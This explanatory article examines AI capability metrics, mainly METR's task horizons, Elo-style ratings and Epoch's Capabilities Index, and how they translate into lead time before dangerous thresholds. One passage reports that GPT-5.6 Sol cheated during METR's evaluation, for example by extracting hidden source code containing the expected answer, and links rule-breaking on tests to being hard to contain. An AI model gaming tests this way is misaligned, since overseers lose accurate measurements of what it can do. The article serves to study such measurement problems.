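| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | | | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5 has had three different horizon estimates, although the model stayed the same. Its estimate rose by more than half when METR changed the tasks, which equals over four months of progress at a doubling time of 207 days. A forecaster who took GPT-5's estimate from one version of the measurement and Opus 4.6's from another would mix the effect of the task change with the real improvement between the models.

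The confidence intervals are also wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit on version 1.0 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of data.

METR has published several doubling times, each from a different set of models. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, using version 1.0 and models released from 2019 to early 2025. In its January 2026 update, METR used version 1.1 and estimated 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

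To see how much the choice matters, suppose the danger threshold is a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of human work. Kwa and colleagues use this milestone because they could not rule out catastrophic harm from an AI with such a horizon. The threshold is about 3.4 doublings above a horizon of 16 hours.

| Models used | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
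| 2019 to early 2025 | 1.0 | 207 days | 3.4× | 23 months |
| Since 2019 | 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6× | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9× | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17× | 10 months |

The first two rows are close even though the task suites differ, so the start date matters more here than the suite version. A later start date better reflects current methods but leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 estimate because it relied on seven frontier models. The longer trends have hardly changed with newer data. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file on a personal dashboard, lists doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026.

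Cotra's forecast shows the risk of relying on the slow trend. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she calculated that doubling a little less than twice a year would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

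The way people estimate how long tasks take humans also affects the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified guessed too low for the easiest problems. That would make weak models' horizons too short and later growth appear too fast.

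### How fewer errors produce longer horizons

A horizon that doubles twice a year sounds like explosive progress, but it can result from a steady fall in mistakes. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model fails at each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the required success rate q and solving for n gives

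n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q)/ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. For a 50% success rate, n is about 0.69/ε, so a model that fails at 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.1% has a horizon of 693. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. If ε halves every seven months and the number of steps is proportional to human time, the horizon doubles every seven months.

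The independence assumption is wrong for METR's tasks, however. If it held, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon for every model, but the measured ratio is usually 4 to 6. A given model would also have roughly the same chance of success on every two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

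Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in the whole dataset were all successes or all failures. The share would be about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on the length of the task and each attempt were independent. Models seem to fail mainly because some tasks contain something they can't do, and much less because of bad luck at a random step.

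Models can also recover from mistakes, so ε in the formula should count only the errors they don't recover from. Of the failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues read, 12 of 31 by a version of GPT-4 failed because the model repeated an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. ε could fall quickly if models get better at checking their own work, and if it reached zero, the horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues accept that a future general AI could technically have an infinite horizon, so the doubling trend could speed up sharply before it reaches a distant threshold.

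### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 few such tasks were left, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for that model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, this uncertainty about one model corresponds to 16 months of lead time.

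The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of all tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement, and Cotra notes that estimates are more common among the long ones. The measured times are biased too, because METR counts only the people who succeeded. Most people who attempted the longest tasks failed, and those who succeeded may have been the fastest workers. If so, these tasks take people longer than their labels indicate, and METR underestimates the best models.

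Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the human contractors, using the same method they use for AI. It was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues believe this figure is artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. Still, it is a reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace a person for two working days.

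METR has also corrected its own analysis. On 3 March 2026 it fixed a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme when data are scarce. The fix lowered the estimated task horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen a lead-time estimate by only six weeks at the 131-day doubling time.

Cheating has a far larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. The estimate is higher when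 they count as successes than when they count as failures.

The highest and lowest of these figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is 20 months of progress at the 131-day pace. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the highest would put it already past the one-month milestone. There is also no neutral way to score the attempts, because finding a hidden answer shows little skill at the intended task, but breaking out of a test's rules may be quite close to the ability that makes an AI hard to contain.

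The trend is probably more reliable than any single horizon estimate, because much of the error shifts all models in the same direction and cancels when one compares them. An unusually hard set of tasks, for example, lowers every model's estimate. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in individual values. The argument is weaker for the newest models because they, unlike older ones, are near the limit of what the suite can measure.

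### Does ten times the length mean ten times the difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve f, which the data can bend but which can never fall as tasks get longer:

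log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log t)

Each AI model has its own ability, but all of them share the same slope and f. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a more complex version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, similar tasks tend to be hard or easy together, and repeated attempts by one model are correlated.

They found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person much longer are barely harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Part of the reason may be that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for short tasks. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing tasks of 5 to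 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

To check that the bend was more than a chance result of the task sample, Nguyen and Fithian grouped similar tasks into 79 families and split the families into five groups. They fitted each statistical model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. On all 12 of their measures of accuracy, both new statistical models did better on average than the straight-line one. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates for these AI models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes estimates of where the frontier is now.

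It has more effect on the interpretation of the past trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But when they plotted each model's linearly rescaled ability score instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's published series (R² = 0.996), and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of tasks models can complete.

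Extending the trend line to 167 hours assumes that the curve relating task length to difficulty stays nearly straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect this. If the curve flattens again at 30 hours, a model that can do week-long tasks might soon do month-long ones. If it steepens, that step could take much longer than the doubling time suggests.

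### The effect of the budget

A horizon also depends on how many tokens an evaluator lets a model use on each task. With more tokens, an agent can try more approaches and check more of its work. METR limits tokens and time, and checks whether the model had enough. The UK's AI Security Institute, which measures horizons on cyber tasks, sets a cap of 2.5 million tokens and reports that without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. A warning based on a test with a low token limit therefore isn't directly comparable to a danger threshold that assumes an attacker can use many more tokens, even if both are in hours.

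In July 2026, METR proposed another metric, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. AI agents tend to do better with smaller budgets and people with larger ones. Each budget includes the cost of computing for experiments, plus the cost of the human's labour or of running the AI.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the metric's first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, although METR calls this figure very uncertain.

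Six AI models then started from the contest's 78th record, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human labour.

The expenditure horizon discards less information than a task horizon because it uses the size of each improvement instead of a pass or a fail. But it would normally rise if running the AI became cheaper, even if the AI could do nothing new. It also has no finite value once an AI beats people at every budget. If a danger depends on whether an AI can do something at all, rather than more cheaply than a person, a rising expenditure horizon may be of little use for estimating the time left.

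### The objections and METR's replies

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a LessWrong post, argues that the time a task takes humans is not a sensible common unit for difficulty. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. The post also argues that progress at tasks with known answers may not predict when AI will be able to make discoveries or overpower humanity, and compares such a prediction to forecasting the moon landing from canoeing records.

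In the comments, one defender replied that the METR trend is an empirical regularity and is useful even without a theory of difficulty. A co-author of the METR paper also pointed to its checks on other kinds of tasks. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the slope carries over to less tidy software work, but almost no evidence that it carries over to discovering a theory or seizing power.

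Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people timed on them were a small and biased sample. The choice of people makes a large difference. On a handful of real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI performance matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. If a danger threshold is based on the time an experienced specialist would need, a forecaster has to convert it before comparing it with METR's task horizons. A factor of 5 to 18 equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

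In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and points out that the tasks cover only software. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that errors in the tasks would distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% trends are similar, METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar too. Under the independent-step formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, though real success curves are flatter than the formula predicts. Which success rate matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs far less reliability than an AI whose plan fails for good if people notice the first attempt.

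METR has started to test models directly on tasks that need judgment. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

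Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI completes their own researchers' tasks. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from a benchmark index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap comes from whose working time is measured, since experts may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A full tenfold difference in speed would reduce the OpenAI gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.

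If the whole 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given horizon on real work five doublings later, or about 22 months later at the 131-day pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. Four months is a short record, and the mix of tasks that researchers give AI may change as models improve. If the difference in growth persists, though, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay, because the doubling time itself would be wrong for real work.

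## What do Elo-style ratings and benchmark indices measure?

Unlike task horizons, Elo ratings and benchmark indices don't depend on how long tasks take people. They can cover a wider range of abilities, but their numbers are harder to interpret. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, whereas a rating of 1,400 or an ECI of 150 means little without other models' scores for comparison.

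### Ratings and winning odds

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his system to rate chess players. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and A's chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. With a 400-point lead, it is 1/1.1, or 91%. To rate real players, a statistician uses the formula in reverse to find the ratings that best fit a set of results, usually counting a draw as half a win.

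The numbers 400 and 10 are conventions. What lies behind them is a quantity called Bradley-Terry strength, γ = 10^(S/400), which gives a simpler formula:

P(A wins) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Fogelson and colleagues explain this as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength, and one draw decides the game. A player with ten tickets has a 10 in 11 chance of beating an opponent with one, which is the 91% above.

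The ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, scaled so that gaining 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten and gaining about 120 points doubles them. A forecaster who expects a model to gain the same number of Elo points every year therefore expects its strength to grow by a constant factor, much like one who expects a task horizon to keep doubling.

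Results can also contradict the formula. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If C is good at what A is bad at, A will win less often, and no single rating for each player can fit all three results.

### Ratings from votes

Public preference leaderboards apply this system to language models. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators then fit ratings to the votes. Voting doesn't require an answer key, so it can cover advice, tone and other qualities that a multiple-choice test can't. The scale also has no top score, so a leaderboard can still distinguish between models that have all mastered a given benchmark.

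The rating gap between two models depends heavily on what the leaderboard's visitors ask. Suppose voters split evenly between two models on three quarters of prompts, but the better model wins 90% of the votes on the remaining quarter, which is harder. It wins 60% of all votes, which gives it a lead of 70 points. On a leaderboard that used only the hard prompts, its lead would be 382 points. If visitors start to ask harder questions, the gap can grow even if neither model changes.

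Ratings are also valid only within the pool of models that produced them. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so someone has to choose where the scale sits. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on one test and GPT-5.5 at 1000 on another. A rating of 1300 is 300 points below the reference model on the first test and 300 points above the reference model on the second. A forecaster who states a danger threshold in Elo points therefore has to take the starting level and the rate of improvement from the same pool as the threshold.

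Ratings also reflect only what voters notice. Someone who asks for legal advice may not spot an error in a fluent answer, and voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted replies. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating by training it to please people, without improving its ability to do difficult work. Conversely, if few visitors ask a model to find security flaws in software, a large improvement in that skill will barely affect its rating.

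Some tests replace the voters with AI models. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, three models from different companies compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Using several judges is meant to reduce any bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family. The test also includes pass-or-fail checks, and Artificial Analysis converts their results into Elo by simulating matches between models.

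The company later changed the formula it fits to these comparisons to allow for unreliable judges. The ratings shifted, although the ranking stayed largely the same. If a model wins 76% of comparisons and the judges never make mistakes, its lead is 200 points. If the judges pick the worse submission one time in ten, the same 76% win rate implies that the model was better in 82.5% of comparisons, which makes its lead about 270 points, a third larger.

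### What board games show about Elo

In board games the rules decide who wins, so ratings don't depend on voters' tastes. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments by Jones (2021) and by Neumann and Gros (2022) in which the ratings of AI systems that play Hex, Connect Four and Pentago rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Thompson and colleagues found the same relationship in 2022 for historical chess and Go programs, including some that did not use machine learning.

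A straight line in rating is a power law in strength. If every tenfold increase in compute C adds a points to the rating, then

strength ∝ C^(a/400)

Suppose a is 400. Doubling the compute then doubles the odds of winning, and compute that grows fivefold a year adds 280 points a year. For estimating lead time, this is close to the best case for a capability metric, because the rating rises predictably with compute, which forecasters can project.

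Chess also shows that such a forecast can leave out how much a rating gain changes results against people. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, even a cheap smartphone can now beat the best human players. By the Elo formula, an engine rated 800 points above the world champion would score 99% against the champion. If its developers added another 400 points, the new version would score 91% against the old one, but its score against the champion would rise only to 99.9%.

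If the danger is an AI that can outwit people, the important point on the scale is where it starts to beat them reliably, and progress after that matters much less. A leaderboard that compares AI models only with each other can't show where that point is. Such a leaderboard would matter more if people relied on other AI systems for defence, because the outcome would then depend on the gap between the attacking AI and the defending one.

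Ratings can also stop rising. A program that plays perfectly can't improve, and two nearly perfect players will mostly draw if the game allows draws. In Jones's experiments, ratings levelled off as programs used more compute to choose moves during play. This result comes from a few games, and nobody knows whether anything like perfect play exists for research or persuasion.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

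The Epoch Capabilities Index uses nearly the same mathematics, with benchmarks in the role of opponents. Ho and colleagues, whose method the ECI follows, compare this to chess puzzles, which can have Elo ratings just as players do. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

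To get from scores to distances, one solves the equation for the difference between ability and difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose two models score 27% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 2 units above it, so they are 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

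At a slope of 1, a gap of 3 units could also appear as scores of 95% and 99.7%. In raw percentages, the second pair of models would look much closer together than the first, but the equation treats the gaps as equal. Whether they are equal depends on whether the S-curve is the right one, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

Overlapping tests let the method compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In an example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, models X and Y score 27% and 88% on the easy one, and models Y and Z score 12% and 50% on the hard one. Y is 3 units above X, and Z is 2 units above Y, so Z is 5 units above X. The equation also implies that X would have scored less than 1% on the hard benchmark and Z about 98% on the easy one.

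In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance either. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models and adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these provide too little overlap. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, which is an advantage for forecasting because a steady rise in the results can't come from an assumption that models improve steadily.

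The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near zero on them. The S-curve is flat there, so a large change in difficulty makes little difference to the expected score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. They also use each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence on the results.

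### Fixing the scale

The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150, much as the Celsius scale was once defined by the freezing and boiling points of water.

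In Ho and colleagues' units, the same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units equals roughly 24 ECI points. The choice between the two units does not affect lead time.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

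Adding new data, unlike changing units, can change which model ranks higher. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new model or benchmark can change the estimated difficulty of old benchmarks, and with it the scores of models whose own results have not changed. In the scores Epoch published with data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In those published with data from September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. The two models' error ranges overlap widely in both sets, so it was never clear which was better.

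Both sets fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the difference between them can't come from a change of zero or unit. The spacing between models changed, which affects the measured speed of progress as well as the models' ranking. Between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, the frontier gained 4.0 points in the older set and 3.1 in the newer one, which is 14 or 11 points a year. Three months is too short a period to forecast from, but mixing the two sets would cause the same kind of error as mixing versions of METR's task suite.

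The uncertainty also grows with distance from the two fixed models, which have no error ranges because their scores are set by definition. In the September 2026 data, the 90% range is 121 to 130 for the original GPT-4 and 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model. For StableLM, an early model at the bottom of the scale, the range is 33 to 72.

### One number for many skills

The equation gives each model a single ability, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification. They chose it to see how well the simplest version would work. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in the actual scores, a good fit that still leaves room for real differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and worse on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini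 models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

A model's overall ability score also doesn't mean it will get similar results on every test. In the data behind Epoch AI's guide to interpreting the index, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. The method handles this gap well by attributing it to the difficulty of the tests. It is less suited to specialised models, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

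Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out. If the danger is an AI that breaks into computer systems, a forecaster who uses the general index could miss a model that is dangerous because of that one skill.

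Developers can also raise an ECI score by tuning models for particular benchmarks, and some of the data are scores they chose to publish. To reduce this bias, Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It leaves out Elo-style leaderboards because the ECI equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

### How fast the ECI has risen

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with a single bend to the scores of frontier models and estimated the date of the bend from the data. They found that the rate of progress rose in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale. Epoch's later analysis of the ECI also found a break in April 2024, with progress about 90% faster afterwards. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Data*, a news summary of an April 2026 update, gives the rates before and after the break as roughly 8.2 and 15.5 points a year.

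In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the data by model type instead of by date. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year up to February 2025.

| Analysis | Slower rate per year | Faster rate per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units, before April 2024 | 0.689 units, after April 2024 | 1.95 |
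| Tech Jack Solutions on Epoch AI's April 2026 update | 8.2 points, before early 2024 | 15.5 points, since early 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6 points, non-reasoning models | 14 points, reasoning models | 2.3 |

The slower rate depends a good deal on where the series begins. In the older set of scores from Epoch AI, the frontier rose from 118.6 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 125.8 with GPT-4 a year later, but only to 126.6 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4, so it includes the slow period after that model but not the jump before it. That is probably part of why it gives 6 points a year instead of 8.

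The break itself is open to some doubt. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm. METR's task horizons provide such evidence, since they also began to grow faster in October 2024, by about 40% according to Epoch. The two series cover many of the same models but use different tests, so a real acceleration seems more likely than a statistical accident, though its size is much less certain.

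Forecasters who all use the ECI can still disagree about lead time if they assume different rates of progress. If the danger threshold is 28 points above today's best model, it is two years away at 14 points a year and nearly five years away at 6. A forecaster who believes reasoning models caused a lasting speedup will use the higher rate, while one who thinks they gave a large but temporary boost should expect the rate to fall again before models reach the threshold.

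The most recent score is above the trend. In the data of 1 September 2026, the highest ECI was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a collection of charts that draws on Epoch's data, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. Epoch's September trend line predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range.

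A lead of 6 points over the trend equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year. One model is not enough to show that the pace has changed again, and some of the lead may come from refitting the index after September. If the next few records are also near the top of the range, a faster trend will become the better explanation.

### Indices that share a name or a purpose

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also reduces many tests to one number, but by a simpler method that does not estimate how difficult each test is. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests, and Artificial Analysis chooses the weights. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score.

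A weighted average treats different kinds of progress as interchangeable, and the amounts it treats as equal can be surprising. To include AA-Briefcase in its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A gain of 400 Elo points therefore adds 3 points to the index. So does answering an extra 30% of the questions correctly in a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy has a weight of 10%.

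On the index, a tenfold rise in the odds of producing better office work therefore counts the same as a gain of 30 percentage points on a quiz. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same Elo gain would have been worth 6 points. Neither divisor is wrong, but they imply different speeds of progress for the same models.

The tests and weights also change between versions. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with harder or newer ones, removed another, changed the weights and reset the reference level of an Elo-based test. By version 5.0.1, the index used a later edition of one of the new tests and no longer included the Elo-based test.

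Changing the grader can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable AI model for some of its grading in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

A company can limit this problem by applying each new version to all the old models, but that is expensive. According to Globaia, version 5 of the index covered only the newest models. Globaia had used the index to chart progress since 2023 and had to switch to the ECI. A forecaster estimating lead time therefore can't set a danger threshold of 50 on one version and keep it for the next. A model's score can fall between versions because the tests became harder, and joining the two series would then show a decline in ability that never happened.

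Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, so within a version the model's score doesn't change as newer models are added. Epoch lets old scores change so that they reflect all the available evidence. Frozen scores are more convenient for a law or company policy that refers to a fixed number, but Epoch's approach is better for measuring a long trend, provided that all the scores come from one edition.

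Anthropic has its own index, which is easy to confuse with Epoch's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, explains that Anthropic introduced its version with the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's index uses the same statistical approach as Epoch's but combines public benchmarks with internal ones. METR used Anthropic's index to study the pace of progress at the company, including models it had not released.

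Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025. The similarity to Epoch's 14 points a year for reasoning models may mean nothing, because Epoch's rate describes the best models from all companies, measured on a different set of benchmarks. Even if both indices gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, they could still score every other model differently. Claude models tend to be strong at coding, for example, so an index with more coding tests would probably show them improving faster.

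Converting between the two indices would require many models with scores on both, and outsiders can't run Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Comparing the ratio of each index's recent growth rate to its earlier one is safer because the size of a point cancels out, although the ratio can still depend on the mix of tests.

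## How much calendar time does the same step take on different metrics?

Converting a step on a metric into calendar time requires assuming a rate of progress. If the metric grows by a constant factor each year, the time in years is the logarithm of the step divided by the logarithm of that factor. If it gains a constant number of points each year, the time is the step divided by the annual gain. The table applies both rules to steps of ten.

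| Metric | Step | Assumed rate | Arithmetic | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10× | 5× a year | log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years | 17 |
| Effective compute | 10× | 15× a year | log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years | 10 |
| Task horizon | 10× (3.32 doublings) | doubles every 89 days | 3.32 × 89 = 296 days | 10 |
| Task horizon | 10× | doubles every 131 days | 3.32 × 131 = 435 days | 14 |
| Task horizon | 10× | doubles every 196 days | 3.32 × 196 = 651 days | 21 |
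| ECI | 10 points | 15.5 points a year | 10 / 15.5 = 0.65 years | 8 |
| ECI | 10 points | 14 points a year | 10 / 14 = 0.71 years | 9 |
| ECI | 10 points | 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 10 / 6 = 1.67 years | 20 |

Ranking the rows of the table against one another would be a mistake. Ten ECI points take about half as long as a tenfold rise in training compute only because Epoch AI chose to put 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If it had put 40 points between them, ten points would take a little over four months.

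Elo ratings have no row in the table because they have no stable annual rate. On a language-model leaderboard, the annual gain depends on what visitors ask as well as on the models. In the earlier example, the better model led by 70 points on mixed prompts and by 382 on hard ones. If that lead were a year's progress, a 100-point step would take 17 months on mixed prompts and about 3 months on hard ones. For a board game, a forecaster could derive a rate from compute growth, but it would apply only to that game.

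### Equal steps, unequal times

The rates in the table are averages over a year or more, but the frontier moves in jumps. In Epoch AI's older set of ECI scores, GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) are 4.2 points apart, a step that took 15 months. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 are 6.8 points apart in the same set and were released three months apart. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the two steps are 3.8 and 6.9 points, or 3 and 26 points a year.

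Picking out two pairs exaggerates the contrast, and o1-preview was an early version of o1. But ten-point steps also took uneven amounts of time. In the September data, the frontier took 15 months to go from its first score above 120 to its first score of 130, then 6 months to pass 140, nearly 8 to reach 150 and 8.5 to pass 160. Some of this unevenness comes from the timing of releases. For example, o1 was the first model past 140, but it scored 142.7, which left only 7.3 points to reach 150.

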